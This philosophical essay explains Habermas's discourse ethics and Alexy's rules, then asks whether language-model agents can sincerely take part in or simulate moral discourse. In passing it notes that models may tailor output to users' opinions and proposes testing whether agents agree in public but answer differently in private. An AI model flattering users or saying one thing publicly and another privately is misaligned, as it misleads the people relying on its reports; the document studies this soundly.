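# Ideal speech conditions as rules for machine-simulated discourse

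## The ideal speech situation and its rules

Discourse ethics is a theory of moral justification that the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They held that a moral norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in an argument free of force and deceit. "Ideal speech situation" was Habermas's early name for the conditions that such an argument would have to meet. In 1978 the legal philosopher Robert Alexy wrote out conditions of this kind as a numbered list of rules, and in 1983 Habermas adopted part of the list. (Both men died in 2026, Habermas on 14 March and Alexy on 5 September.)

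Some of Alexy's rules resemble the procedural rules of a meeting, in that they fix who may speak and what a speaker may challenge. This has tempted researchers to build them into dialogue software and, more recently, into simulated debates between language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. But Habermas had something other than procedural rules for meetings in mind, and this affects what such a simulation could achieve.

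### Agreement and justified agreement

Suppose that the farmers along a river agree on a rule for drawing water in a drought. The farmers upstream control the sluice and threaten to close it unless everyone signs. Everyone has a sensible reason to sign and does so, but the signatures hardly show that the rule is fair. In *Communicative Ethics*, an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, Habermas (1998) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. The farmers have a *Vereinbarung*, a contract that each party accepts from his own point of view and for his own ends. A justified norm needs an *Einverständnis*, an agreement that people reach because the reasons have convinced them that the norm deserves their acceptance.

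Immanuel Kant proposed a test for norms that one person can carry out alone, by asking whether he or she could will that everyone act on the same principle. Habermas objects that this works only if people can reliably imagine themselves in everyone else's situation. Kant could take that for granted because he assumed that people's lives and interests were broadly alike. Where people differ in religion and way of life, a rule that looks harmless to one person may be ruinous to another, and the first person may never discover this by thinking harder. So people have to examine the norm together, each from his or her own understanding of the world.

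Agreement also matters, in Habermas's account, because it helps to make a moral norm valid. By contrast, agreement on a factual claim after a good discussion is at best a sign that the claim is true, since the facts would be the same without it. Habermas still allows that people who agree on a norm may be mistaken.

Habermas had met the underlying problem earlier, over factual claims. His essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth", 1973) defends a consensus theory, in which calling a statement true means claiming that people who entered into argument about it, at any time, could reach a well-founded agreement on it. But people often agree on falsehoods, so the theory needs some way to pick out the agreements that count. Following the philosopher Kuno Lorenz, Habermas recognized that if a second agreement has to certify the first as rational, then a third has to certify the second, and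 so on without end. To avoid this regress, he looked at the form of the discussion.

He called a speech situation ideal when nothing hinders communication, neither outside influences nor constraints that arise from the structure of communication itself. The structural constraints disappear, he argued, when all participants have the same chances to choose and perform speech acts (the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, asking or promising). The essay spells this symmetry out in four conditions:

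- All potential participants have an equal chance to open a discussion and keep it going, through speech and reply, question and answer.
- All have an equal chance to put forward interpretations, assertions, explanations and justifications, and to challenge those of others, so that no prior opinion stays out of reach of criticism.
- All have an equal chance to express their attitudes, feelings and wishes, so that they are open with one another and with themselves.
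- All have an equal chance to command and to refuse, to permit and to forbid, to make promises and to demand an account, so that no obligation binds one side only.

The conditions on self-expression and on commands also apply outside the discussion, because Habermas worded them as requirements on the speakers in their lives as agents. Equal speaking time is by far the easiest part of the ideal to arrange, but it does not satisfy these conditions. A downstream farmer who owes money to the owner of the sluice might get as much speaking time as his creditor and still not meet them, because he cannot refuse the creditor anything after the meeting.

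### Validity claims, communicative and strategic action

When a flight attendant asks a passenger to stop smoking, the passenger might doubt that a cigarette on board is dangerous, dispute her authority to forbid it, or suspect that she does not mean the request seriously. Each doubt challenges a different claim that she has implicitly raised: that her assumptions about the world are true, that the norm behind the request is right, and that she is sincere. Habermas calls these validity claims, and his early essays count intelligibility as a fourth. Hearers usually don't challenge them. When a hearer does, the speaker owes reasons, and the two may set aside the business at hand to argue over the disputed claim itself. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this kind of argument. People settle disputes about truth in theoretical discourse and disputes about norms in practical discourse.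 Sincerity has no discourse of its own, since a speaker under suspicion cannot prove by further argument that he means what he says, and hearers have to judge from his behavior.

A bank robber who shouts "Hands up!" also issues an instruction, but he relies on his gun and offers nothing that a hearer could accept or reject on its merits. Habermas calls this strategic action, in contrast to communicative action, in which speakers try to reach an understanding through claims they are ready to defend. The contrast predates his theory of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that his early critique of government by experts already distinguished action based on the choice of efficient means from interaction between people. Strategic action can be open, as with the robber, or hidden, as with a salesman who feigns concern for a customer and depends on her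 believing that he is communicating in good faith.

Habermas thought strategic speech was parasitic on communicative speech because it borrows its meaning from ordinary use. The argument is plausible for lies but weaker for open threats, since everyone understands a robber's demand without supposing that a norm entitles him to the money. Ernst Tugendhat was among the critics who pressed Habermas on open strategic action, and Habermas revised his account more than once. For the rules of discourse, it is enough to note that two people can utter the same sentences, one to find out whether a norm is right and the other to win, and that a transcript may not show which was which.

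### The numbered rules

Alexy's 1978 essay "Eine Theorie des praktischen Diskurses" stated the conditions of discourse as rules. Habermas selected some of them for his 1983 essay "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification". Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990) printed English translations of both essays in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, with Habermas's in excerpts. The rules below are paraphrased and use the numbering in Habermas's essay.

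Logical rules:

- **1.1** Speakers may not contradict themselves.
- **1.2** A speaker who applies a predicate to one object must be prepared to apply it to every other object that resembles the first in all relevant respects.
- **1.3** Different speakers may not use the same expression with different meanings.

Rules of sincerity and relevance:

- **2.1** Speakers may assert only what they really believe.
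- **2.2** Anyone who disputes a statement or norm that is not under discussion must give a reason for doing so.

Rules of access, equal speech and non-coercion:

- **3.1** Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
- **3.2** Everyone may (a) question any assertion, (b) introduce any assertion, and (c) express his or her attitudes, desires and needs.
- **3.3** No coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from exercising the rights in 3.1 and 3.2.

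Rules 1.1 to 1.3 apply to arguments as finished products, and someone arguing alone could follow or break the first two. Rule 1.2 is the old demand to treat like cases alike. If a farmer claims extra water for his orchard because trees, unlike wheat, take ten years to replace, he has to accept the same claim for his neighbour's orchard. People can apply the rule only once they know which similarities are relevant, and they often disagree about this in moral disputes.

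Rule 2.1 concerns whether a speaker believes what they say, which nobody else can inspect. Rule 2.2, by contrast, assigns a burden of argument, and a chairperson can apply it by listening. It also limits rule 3.2. Without that limit, one participant could stall a discussion forever by questioning whatever came to mind.

People usually mean the third group of rules when they speak of the ideal speech situation. Read literally, rule 3.2 only grants permissions. It does not require equal time or an equal number of turns, so a meeting in which everyone may speak but two people do all the talking would comply. Habermas read it more strongly, as a guarantee of equal opportunity, in line with the symmetry conditions of 1973. The "internal" coercion in rule 3.3 is harder to define. Writers in Habermas's tradition take it to include ideology, meaning beliefs that make an arrangement look natural and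 unalterable, so that the people it harms never think of objecting. Those people do not experience any coercion, and an observer who counts interruptions and threats will not find any either.

When Habermas returned to the subject in the 1990s, he reduced the list to four features of argument. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded, all have an equal opportunity to contribute, participants must mean what they say, and communication must be free of external and internal coercion, so that only the better reasons lead anyone to accept or reject a claim. These correspond to rules 3.1, 3.2, 2.1 and 3.3. He left out the logical rules, presumably because he took them for granted. His formulations also differ on who counts. Rule 3.1 admits everyone who can speak and act, the later list protects those with something relevant to contribute, and his moral principles refer to everyone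 concerned. These are different groups of people. For example, a water rule affects a newborn child who cannot argue about it, and a hydrologist from another country can contribute without having anything at stake.

None of these lists includes a definition of a better argument. Habermas leaves it out on purpose. He writes that the standards for good reasons can themselves come up for discussion, so the procedure has to take the place of a definition. Whether a procedure can do that is a separate question.

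### Principles D and U

The rules of discourse apply equally well to a factual argument about the age of a fossil and a normative one about water rights. They don't by themselves provide a test for moral norms, so Habermas added two principles.

According to the discourse principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse. The principle states a condition that valid norms would meet if it is possible to justify norms at all. It leaves open what kind of argument would justify them, and Habermas came to think that it also has uses outside morality, in legislation and law.

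Principle U, for universalization, fills that gap for morality. Under U, a norm is valid when all concerned could jointly and without coercion accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each individual's interests and value-orientations. The 1983 version also required the parties to prefer those consequences to the ones they would expect from known alternatives. The later wording drops that comparison and adds "value-orientations", which Habermas explains as a way to keep the self-understanding of particular people or groups from being marginalized. Under the earlier version, the farmers have to compare their drought rule with the other rules they know of, while under the later one they could accept a tolerable rule even if a better one was available.

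The 1973 essay gives the clearest account of why a special principle is necessary. Habermas borrowed a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into a claim, the data offered for it, a warrant that justifies the step from data to claim, and the backing for the warrant. In Toulmin's example, Harry is a British subject (claim) because he was born in Bermuda (data), and people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects (warrant) because of certain statutes (backing). In a moral argument, the warrant is a norm, and the backing is people's needs and how the norm affects them. For example, the claim "You must stop pumping at noon" might rest on the river having fallen below a certain mark (data), a norm that users cut back equally when it does (warrant), and what equal cuts would mean for everybody's crops and households (backing).

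The last item, a description of consequences, does not logically entail the norm, however complete the description is. The sciences face a similar gap between a finite number of observations and a general law, which induction bridges. Habermas proposed that universalization plays the same role in moral argument, where the step from consequences to norm is legitimate when everyone could accept the consequences. U thus adds a standard of relevance to Alexy's numbered rules, which govern how the farmers treat one another as speakers. It determines what their speeches have to establish and requires each of them to look at the result from the position of all the others, which may mean revising how they describe themselves and their own needs.

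Habermas wanted to show that anyone who argues seriously is already committed to U. His sketch starts from the four features of argument. If everyone concerned is included and has equal rights to speak, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can influence the outcome. If there is also no deception or coercion, nothing except reasons can influence it. And since the participants assume that the others aim to agree, their acceptance can only be joint. Habermas derives U from these points and a general idea of what it is to justify a norm.

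The step from equal rights to equal weight is the doubtful one. Inclusion and equal speaking rights ensure that everyone can object to a reason that slights their interests, but not that everyone will object or that the objection will succeed. The downstream farmers might be sincerely persuaded that the older estates deserve more water. To rule this out, one has to assume that justifying a norm means showing it to be equally good for all, which is close to what the derivation was supposed to establish. Habermas describes U as a proposal arrived at "abductively", that is, as a hypothesis that makes sense of moral argument. He offers only a sketch that makes U plausible, and he adds that it needs support from a historical account of how modern societies developed.

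Other critics have called the derivation circular because it assumes equality and freedom as rules of arguing and then derives them as morality. Habermas answers that the rules are not moral rules. An equal right to speak in an argument does not entail a right to equal treatment outside it, and the ban on coercion applies only to the argument. Moral obligations attach only to the norms that people bring into the discourse and test there. His 1983 essay was less categorical, granting that some rules of the second group have ethical content, such as the mutual recognition of speakers.

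The separation matters for answering Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who had studied under Habermas. In 1988 Hoppe used the same observation, that arguing presupposes certain norms, to defend private property. He claimed that arguing presupposes exclusive control over one's own body and the prior appropriation of scarce resources, so nobody can deny those rights in an argument without contradiction. On Habermas's terms, Hoppe's mistake is to turn what a speaker needs during an argument into a right that holds after it. Only someone who keeps the rules of discourse as thin as Habermas says they are can give this reply. A reader who thinks Habermas derives an egalitarian morality from those rules will find it harder to object when Hoppe derives a libertarian one.

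### The status of the ideal

Habermas claimed that people who argue in earnest cannot help presupposing the rules, and he did not propose them as good practice. He tried to show this by pointing to performative contradictions, in which what a speaker says conflicts with what he must assume in saying it. One of his examples in 1983 is the sentence "Using lies, I finally convinced H that p." Lies can talk a person into a belief, but convincing someone means giving reasons that the person can examine, and the speaker says he used lies instead. A group contradicts itself in the same way when it reports having convinced itself of a norm after silencing the people who opposed it.

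In Habermas's account, the presuppositions of argument are unavoidable even though no real discussion fulfils them. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), he explains this with elections. People would not vote unless they assumed that each vote counts. The assumption is an idealisation and may be partly false, but it keeps people going to the polls. When experience contradicts it for long enough, they stay at home or turn to populists. The presuppositions of argument work in a similar way. Participants assume that they are talking about the same things, that the others mean what they say, and that only good reasons count. These assumptions sustain everyday cooperation and also give critics a standard for judging actual discussions.

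In the same interview Habermas regretted the phrase "ideal speech situation", which he said he had first published in 1972. He called it thoroughly misleading because it reifies a set of assumptions, making them sound like a state of affairs that somebody could bring about. He had already tried to prevent this misunderstanding in the 1983 essay by comparing the rules of discourse with those of chess. The rules of chess determine what happens on the board, so a player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing, whereas the rules of discourse only put into words what arguers tacitly assume, and people can argue while falling well short of them. Habermas never ruled out design, however. He added that because arguments take place under limits of time and place, institutional arrangements are needed to keep the conditions close enough to what participants assume.

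Many political scientists went further and treated the ideal as a specification. Some scored parliamentary debates against it, and others organised citizens' assemblies with random selection to secure equality, briefing materials to secure informed reasoning, and trained facilitators to secure fairness. The political theorist Marit Hammond (2025) argues that this misreads Habermas's theory of democracy. She points out that Habermas rejected Joshua Cohen's proposal that social institutions should mirror an ideal procedure of deliberation as far as possible, replying that democratic procedures are embedded in contexts they cannot regulate. In 2005 he called it puzzling to see his standard of practical discourse turned into a list of criteria, and in 2023 he still complained of a persistent misunderstanding. Hammond concludes that deliberative democracy is a political culture in which citizens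 expect power to be justified and keep objecting when it is not. On her reading, such a culture does not require any practice modelled on the ideal speech situation.

Hammond also thinks that staging such a practice can do harm. The organisers of an assembly choose the question and the format and teach participants how to behave, whereas criticism of domination has to come from the citizens themselves. An orderly event may then lend legitimacy to an arrangement that its participants never had the chance to question. Still, she allows that assemblies could spread deliberative habits among the wider public. Hammond also argues that the ideal is useful because it is unattainable. Every actual agreement falls short of it, so there is always a ground for reopening the agreement. This reverses a familiar objection from Chantal Mouffe, a critic of deliberative democracy, who holds that power shapes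 every discussion and that aiming at a rational consensus only hides that power.

Her case is strong for the democratic theory, where Habermas's own words support her, but it applies only partly to moral norms. Principle D ties a norm's validity to what people could accept in a practical discourse, and Habermas never gave up the view that people have to examine norms together. Discourse is therefore still needed, even if no actual discourse can count as the ideal one. The rules are better for finding flaws in a discourse than for certifying its result. A broken rule is a reason to distrust the resulting agreement. Keeping every rule that anyone could check removes some of those reasons, but the participants may still be wrong.

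### Language models as speakers

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text, so it can answer a question or argue for a position. Researchers who simulate discourse usually use several agents. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a turn in an exchange with other models. The system prompt contains the standing instructions an agent receives before the exchange begins, such as to speak for the downstream farmers and give reasons for its claims. The interaction protocol is the part of the simulation program that determines which agent speaks when, which messages each agent sees, and when the exchange ends. In multi-agent debate, a common procedure, several agents answer the same question, receive one another's answers and may then revise their own.

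A designer can therefore put a rule of discourse in either the system prompt or the interaction protocol. In the prompt, rule 3.2 is a request to let everyone speak, which a model may not follow. In the protocol, it can be a loop that gives each agent its turn. It then works like a rule of chess, because an agent cannot speak out of turn. Rule 2.1, which requires speakers to believe what they assert, is easy to put in a prompt, but a protocol that controls only turns and messages cannot enforce it. It is also unclear whether language models believe anything.

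## Sincerity and the difference between simulated and actual discourse

A simulated debate about the farmers' drought rule could follow every rule that a protocol can enforce, and its arguments might be better than any the farmers would have thought of. Habermas held that such a debate still could not justify the drought rule, simply because the farmers had taken no part in it. More recent writers add that language models are the wrong kind of speaker for a discourse, even when people also take part.

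### Why the people affected have to take part

Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, described discourse ethics as an attempt to reformulate Kant's ethics by grounding moral norms in communication, by which he meant conversations that people actually hold. In his 1983 essay, he wrote that the theory depends on the assumptions that people can argue over what is right much as they argue over what is true, and that nobody can justify a norm by working through a hypothetical argument in their own head.

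One of his reasons, which he also gave against Kant's test, is that people misjudge one another's interests, so the downstream farmers have to speak for themselves. In this sense, each person has the final say on what their own interests are.

Habermas allows that people can be wrong about their own interests. They describe their needs in terms that come from a shared culture, and others may criticize those terms. Suppose a farmer insists that he needs water for his orchard. While arguing with his neighbors, he may come to see that his real concern is keeping the farm in the family, which he could also do by growing a crop that needs less water. The neighbors can suggest this description, but he has to agree that it fits him. Habermas therefore holds that nobody can say yes or no on another participant's behalf.

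He also thinks the participants need to know that they became convinced together. On his account, a moral argument begins when an earlier consensus has broken down, and it succeeds when the parties form a common will again. If a consultant correctly predicted which rule everyone would accept, the farmers would not yet have agreed on anything.

Habermas and the American philosopher John Rawls disagreed over the same concerns. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own wealth, talents or religion. Because the veil hides everything that might make them disagree, they all reason alike, and Rawls accepted that one of them could represent the rest. Habermas objected that a lone philosopher can then carry out the whole exercise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rebuked Rawls for designing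 a society's basic norms "on the drafting table", which he thought citizens should do themselves. Rawls replied that the imagined choice only represents an argument, which actual citizens then have to assess.

A simulated debate differs from both Kant's test and Rawls's because its agents can have different trades, histories and religions. But a designer writes those histories, or has a model write them, and a model works out what follows from them. If one model produces all the speeches, a single system reasons for everyone, as a novelist does for her characters. Running each agent on a different company's model would solve that problem, but the people affected would still be absent. Habermas's argument therefore depends less on the number of minds than on whether those people take part.

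Principle D seems to allow for simulation, since it refers to norms that *could* meet with everyone's approval. If validity depends on a possible agreement, an accurate enough simulation might show whether people would agree. Habermas can answer that people partly form their interests in the discussion, so there may be no settled fact beforehand about what they would accept. This answer is convincing when people have not yet thought the question through. It is less convincing in plain cases, since we can know without a discussion that farmers who share water would reject a rule giving all of it to one family.

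McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, attacked the contrast between joint and solitary reasoning. According to the Stanford entry, he argued that joint acceptance can mean either that everyone's independent judgments coincide or that the participants reach a single collective judgment. He thought that Habermas wanted a collective judgment and that this idea is incoherent, because each participant would have to withhold judgment until all the others had given theirs, so nobody would have a reason to judge the norm from his own position. A norm would also lose its validity as soon as someone broke it, and the others could not then criticize the offender. But if independent judgments are enough, a simulation could in principle predict each one. A middle position is that each farmer can judge for himself after hearing the others, who may change his mind. This makes discussion necessary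 without requiring anyone to wait for a collective verdict.

No actual discourse can include everyone whom a norm affects, so Habermas allows "advocatory" discourses, in which participants imagine the point of view of absent people and argue on their behalf. At the limit, two people might speak for all of humanity, including the unborn, and the Stanford entry concludes that little then separates their dialogue from one person's reflection. Allowing such discourses rules out an absolute ban on speaking for others. The newborn child whom the water rule affects needs an advocate, and if a stranger may imagine the child's interests, it is hard to see why a language model may not suggest what they are. But the downstream farmers can come to the meeting and speak for themselves, so this reasoning does not justify representing them when the organizers never asked them.

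### Whether a language model can take part

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that if the farmers do attend and a chatbot joins them, the chatbot would not be a participant in Habermas's sense. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's implicit knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of it. Habermas extended competence to include the know-how people need to address one another and reach an understanding. Monti grants that language models perform impressively, but says they produce sentences differently from people. Following recent work in cognitive science, he separates the ability to form correct sentences, which models have largely mastered, from the ability to use language to get things done with others in the world, where they fall short.

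Monti then takes up the validity claims one at a time. A person who claims that something is true relies on a relation to the natural world, where she can check the claim. When she claims that a norm is right, she relies on her relations with other members of a society. When she claims to be sincere, she relies on an inner life, and her later conduct can bear out the claim. Monti holds that a chatbot has none of these relations. Its factual statements derive from its training texts, it belongs to no society, and its talk of feelings is a product of its design. It can change a statement that a user challenges, but it has no experience of its own with which to judge the challenge. He concludes that chatbots give a communicative performance but have communicative competence only in a derivative sense, which depends on claims people made in the training texts.

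Monti then turns from competence to agency and gives two arguments that chatbots lack it. First, communicative agents share a lifeworld, Habermas's term for the background of common knowledge and practices that makes mutual understanding possible, and people become responsible speakers by growing up in one. A chatbot is trained on texts from that background but is not part of it. Second, agents must be able to reconsider, in light of reasons, what guides them. A chatbot adapts to its user, but Monti argues that it cannot question or change the operating rules its developers impose. If they ban a word, the chatbot cannot use it, nor can it contest and revise the ban. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", speakers that perform without agency.

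So when a farmer comes away from a chatbot convinced, the chatbot has not become convinced with him, even if it generated a sentence saying it had. Any rethinking of values was the farmer's alone, so by Habermas's standard he reasoned by himself, with the help of an unusually responsive text.

Monti's claims about the natural world fit a chatbot that only produces text better than they fit an agent with access to instruments. An agent that can read the river gauge, predict tomorrow's level and compare the prediction with the next reading has some means of checking what it asserts. The banned word is also a poor test of agency. A press officer who has to avoid certain words and lacks the authority to change the policy can still take part in a discourse, because she has her own view of the policy. The question at issue is whether a model that writes a good criticism of its instructions has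 such a view.

The argument from social membership holds up better. A model does not draw water or owe its neighbors anything, and it will not have to live under the rule. Monti considers whether explainable AI, systems that can account for their own output, would narrow the gap between simulated and actual discourse. A chatbot that could show which training sources lay behind a statement would at least treat its user as someone it owes reasons to, but it would still not be a member of the community.

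In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from democratic theory while granting the machine much more. Pressly imagines Citibot, a publicly owned program, free to all, that deliberates at least as well as people do. It would be patient and well informed, and could find the relevant point in a rambling, angry speech. But Pressly argues that Citibot cannot be a partner in deliberation as a fellow citizen can, even if it is given a biography and a personality. Two citizens could have been born into each other's circumstances, which gives each a reason to take the other's arguments as seriously as their own, whereas nobody could have been born a program. Only the citizen can close the other's window. The resulting laws bind citizens under threat of punishment, but nobody can punish Citibot, although an operator can modify or delete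 it. Citizens also continue to share the same streets and buses after the argument is over.

Pressly's case is about people who talk to machines, and part of it does not apply when every speaker is an agent. No agent in an ordinary simulation can switch off another, and any of them could have received another's prompt. In these respects the agents are more equal than any two farmers, but only because none of them has anything to lose. The argument from accountability still applies in full, because principle U requires that everyone concerned be able to accept the consequences of the water rule, and agents that will never live under it cannot accept them for themselves.

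Agents may still have something to contribute. Like the hydrologist from another country, they don't need a stake in the norm to point out a problem with it, although they would need one to consent to it.

### Three meanings of sincerity

Software designers have treated rule 2.1, the sincerity rule, in opposite ways: some agent communication languages, which are formats for messages between programs, made the sender's belief a formal condition of an assertion, while the authors of Plurals, a system for simulated deliberation, left sincerity out. Part of the difficulty is that the word "sincerity" covers several things:

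- **Belief:** the speaker believes what she says.
- **Candor:** she says in front of others what she would say if they were not listening.
- **Faithful representation:** she gives an accurate account of a view that someone has assigned to her.

Faithful representation, candor and critical reflection often occur separately. A lawyer can faithfully represent a client she privately thinks is in the wrong, and a candid person may have learned his opinions by rote without ever asking whether they are true.

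A role-playing agent cannot meet the requirement of belief as rule 2.1 intends it, whether or not language models have beliefs. If the model has none, it has nothing to be sincere about, and if it has some, an instruction to speak for the downstream farmers overrides them. The same model may speak for the upstream farmers a moment later. Monti cites research suggesting that a model has no stable values of its own and that the context, including the developer's instructions, determines which cultural perspective it expresses. Adding "say only what you believe" to the farmer's prompt therefore conflicts with the instruction to play the farmer, unless "you" means the farmer, in which case it only requires the character to be consistent. Hearers also cannot judge the agent's sincerity by its later behavior, because a simulated farmer who promises to save water has no real field to irrigate.

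Candor is easier to examine because it concerns the relation between two statements. An experimenter can ask an agent the same question in the debate and in a channel hidden from the other agents, then compare the answers. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter has to repeat the question many times in both settings and look for a gap larger than that variation. If the private question comes at the end, an answer that differs from the agent's opening statement may only reflect arguments made since. The experimenter must also keep the role constant. Asking the simulated farmer in private whether he accepts the rule tests whether the character is hiding something. Telling the model to drop the role and answer for itself does not test this, because role-play would normally produce a difference anyway.

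Agents could pass such a test by giving the same answer in private as in public. Their answers would then not depend on which other agents were listening. This matters for interpreting a consensus, because if agents agree in public but give the opposite answer in private, the debate has produced conformity at best. Passing would not show that the agents believe their answers, since the private answer is also a response to a prompt, and the assurance that nobody else will read it is part of that prompt. People also adjust their answers to please an interviewer, but an experimenter can at least assume that they have an opinion to conceal.

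Faithful representation suits role-playing agents best, since an agent can represent a view without holding it, as long as somebody does hold it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI-delegated deliberation", in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users. Delegation is appealing because deliberation takes more time and attention than most people can spare, even when software helps to combine their contributions. A user who can read what an agent said in her name can object that she never held that view. If the agent instead plays a "downstream farmer" whom a designer made up, there is no such person to object, and the agent may be faithfully following a prompt that describes a stereotype.

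Even an agent that represents a real user faces a problem when the other side makes a good point. If it sticks to its instructions, it is an advocate, and a debate among such agents is closer to a negotiation between fixed positions than to a discourse. If it gives way, it has revised the user's account of her interests without consulting her, which Habermas does not allow anyone to do. The agent could instead ask her what she makes of the argument, but this would take up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

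### Objections, rehearsals and forecasts

Agreement among simulated farmers cannot justify a norm, if only because the people affected are absent. Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, do not claim that it can. They want simulations to support human judgment, and they warn against letting a computer's verdict replace citizens' own discussion. The arguments about sincerity and agency have little force against such a proposal, because its value does not depend on the simulated speakers meaning what they say.

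Rountree and Gastil illustrated their idea with a simulation run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. Their published prompts have the model write ten personas, check whether any group is missing, divide the personas into small groups, list values and policy options, weigh the options and finally rank them. One model thus supplies everyone's position, much as Kant's solitary reasoner does, but with far more material to draw on. The last prompt also requires the rankings to match the personas' values and perspectives. This is sensible if the aim is to display a range of opinion, but it tends to tie each vote to the persona's original description, whereas Habermas would expect participants to have revised their views by then.

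Such a simulation can still turn up good objections. In a discussion of mental health in schools, a simulated teacher asked where the information would go if schools began to track it, and a simulated principal pointed out that students in unsafe homes may not want their parents involved. A school board can look into both points whether or not GPT-4o believes them. But a transcript with no serious objections doesn't show that none exist, since the training data may lack them. Rountree and Gastil note that such data favor dominant views and people of higher social status, and that a model may tailor its output to its user's opinions. They would use simulated personas to supply missing perspectives in low-stakes settings, such as a class whose students come from similar backgrounds, but not as a substitute for inviting marginalized groups.

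Simulations could also serve as rehearsals. Rountree and Gastil suggest that trainee facilitators intervene in a simulated discussion, see how the participants respond, and then try again with the same group. An experienced colleague could go over the transcripts with them and explain what real people might have done differently. The exercise does not aim to justify a norm, so the people a norm would affect do not need to be present.

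Pressly objects even to practice of this kind. People who get used to a patient and articulate program may lose the skill of following a muddled argument and their tolerance for the neighbor who makes it. Pressly cites an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, in which students who wrote essays with a language model found the work easier but were less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Essay writing differs from deliberation, and Pressly concedes that AI moderation has made participants more tolerant of opposing views in some studies. The danger seems greater for citizens who talk to a program instead of their neighbors than for trainees who are about to meet them. Monti worries that a chatbot supplies the words in which its users interpret their own needs. A farmer who had rehearsed with one might arrive at the meeting with a description of his interests that developers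 had helped to shape and no neighbor had challenged.

Forecasting is the most ambitious use of simulated deliberation. In one of Rountree and Gastil's scenarios, a health official facing a new virus simulates a deliberation within minutes, edits a summary of the likely points of contention, and sends it to the communities concerned in the first 72 hours. The summary only has to be useful if it serves as a draft for people to correct, but it needs testing if it is meant to predict what they would conclude. Rountree and Gastil propose that later research compare simulated with human deliberations, for example on whether groups become less polarized and whether opinions shift as participants learn more.

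Even a simulation that perfectly reproduced records of human deliberation could not show that a norm was justified. Those records show what people accepted under actual conditions, including any threats and ingrained beliefs. The simulation would therefore predict that the farmers sign when the owners of the sluice threaten to close it. Principle D concerns what the farmers could accept without such pressure, and there are no records of fully unconstrained discourse to check a model against. Finding out what the farmers would say without the threat would require removing it and asking them.

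## Whether "the better argument" can be defined without taking a moral side

Suppose the owners of the sluice withdraw their threat and the farmers discuss the drought rule again. Everyone ends up supporting it, and they all say they were convinced by the argument that equal cuts would leave every household with enough to live on. On Habermas's account, the better argument has prevailed, but it is not obvious what made it better. It may be better because everyone would accept it in a discussion like this one. Or it may be better for some other reason, which explains why everyone would accept it, and it would have been just as good if the farmers had been too stubborn to see that.

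In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In *Situating the Self*, the philosopher Seyla Benhabib (1992) uses this question to explain what it means to take a moral point of view. People take it when they stop treating a rule as valid merely because their parents or their tribe accept it, and begin to ask whether it is fair. The participants in an ideal discussion are also a group, so one can ask whether they accept a rule because it is fair, or whether it is fair because they accept it.

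### If people accept an argument because it is better

Most people who argue about a moral rule probably assume that it is right or wrong whether or not they agree on it. A farmer who changes his mind about a rule believes he has noticed something about it that he had missed. On this view, agreement after a free discussion is evidence that the rule is right, much as agreement among several surveyors is evidence of a field's size. The evidence may be strong, since each surveyor can catch the others' mistakes, but the field would be the same size even if they had all misread their instruments.

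Albrecht Wellmer, a philosopher and former assistant to Habermas, argued in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986) that agreement on a claim adds no further reason to accept it. Someone convinced by an argument already has the reasons it contains, and learning that they convinced everyone else doesn't give her a new one. She also can't tell from the outward form of a discussion whether its result is rational, because she has to judge whether the reasons were good. Nineteenth-century physicists could have agreed on Newton's mechanics in a flawless discussion and would still have been wrong about very fast bodies. Ferrara observes in *Critical Theory And Its Discontents* that rational consensus was central to Habermas's approach to knowledge as well as ethics. The objection therefore affects both.

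Wellmer's point is strongest for a person who has examined all the reasons and has no doubts about her own judgment. For the rest of us, other people's agreement is of some use because it makes it less likely that we have overlooked something. But it is only a check on our reasoning and does not make the conclusion right.

Ernst Tugendhat went further, arguing that the need for reasons cannot explain why everyone affected by a norm has to take part in discussing it. If reasons decide whether the norm is right, one careful person could, in principle, weigh them alone. Tugendhat thought everyone has to take part because people who have to live under a norm have a claim to share in the decision about it. In a passage that Lafont (2002) quotes in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, he says that the actual agreement is decisive and that nobody may dismiss it as not rational.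 He calls the agreement an act of the will, and says that the problem it addresses is who has the power to decide what is permitted. The farmers' meeting would then resemble a vote more than an inquiry, and a good argument may win votes there, but the result would not determine which arguments are good.

Habermas always rejected this reading and insisted that moral discourse gives people knowledge. He therefore owed an account of what the knowledge is about.

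### If an argument is better because people accept it

On the opposite view, an argument is better because people would accept it under ideal conditions. But the participants need a reason to accept it. A farmer deciding whether to accept the argument for equal cuts gets no help from asking whether everyone, himself included, would accept it under ideal conditions, since that is what he is trying to work out. He will look instead at what the cuts would do to people's crops. If those effects give him a reason to accept the argument, he has that reason before anyone has accepted it.

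A defender of this view can distinguish what reasons do from what agreement does. Reasons persuade legislators to vote for a bill, but the vote makes it law. Similarly, reasons might persuade each participant to accept a norm, while their joint acceptance makes it valid. Habermas says something close to this. In his account, an agreement on a norm expresses both the fallible reasoning of people who have convinced one another and the freedom of people who see themselves as making the rules they must obey. Moral insight is therefore partly discovery and partly construction. But passing a bad bill does not make it good, and Habermas needs agreement to have something like that effect on norms.

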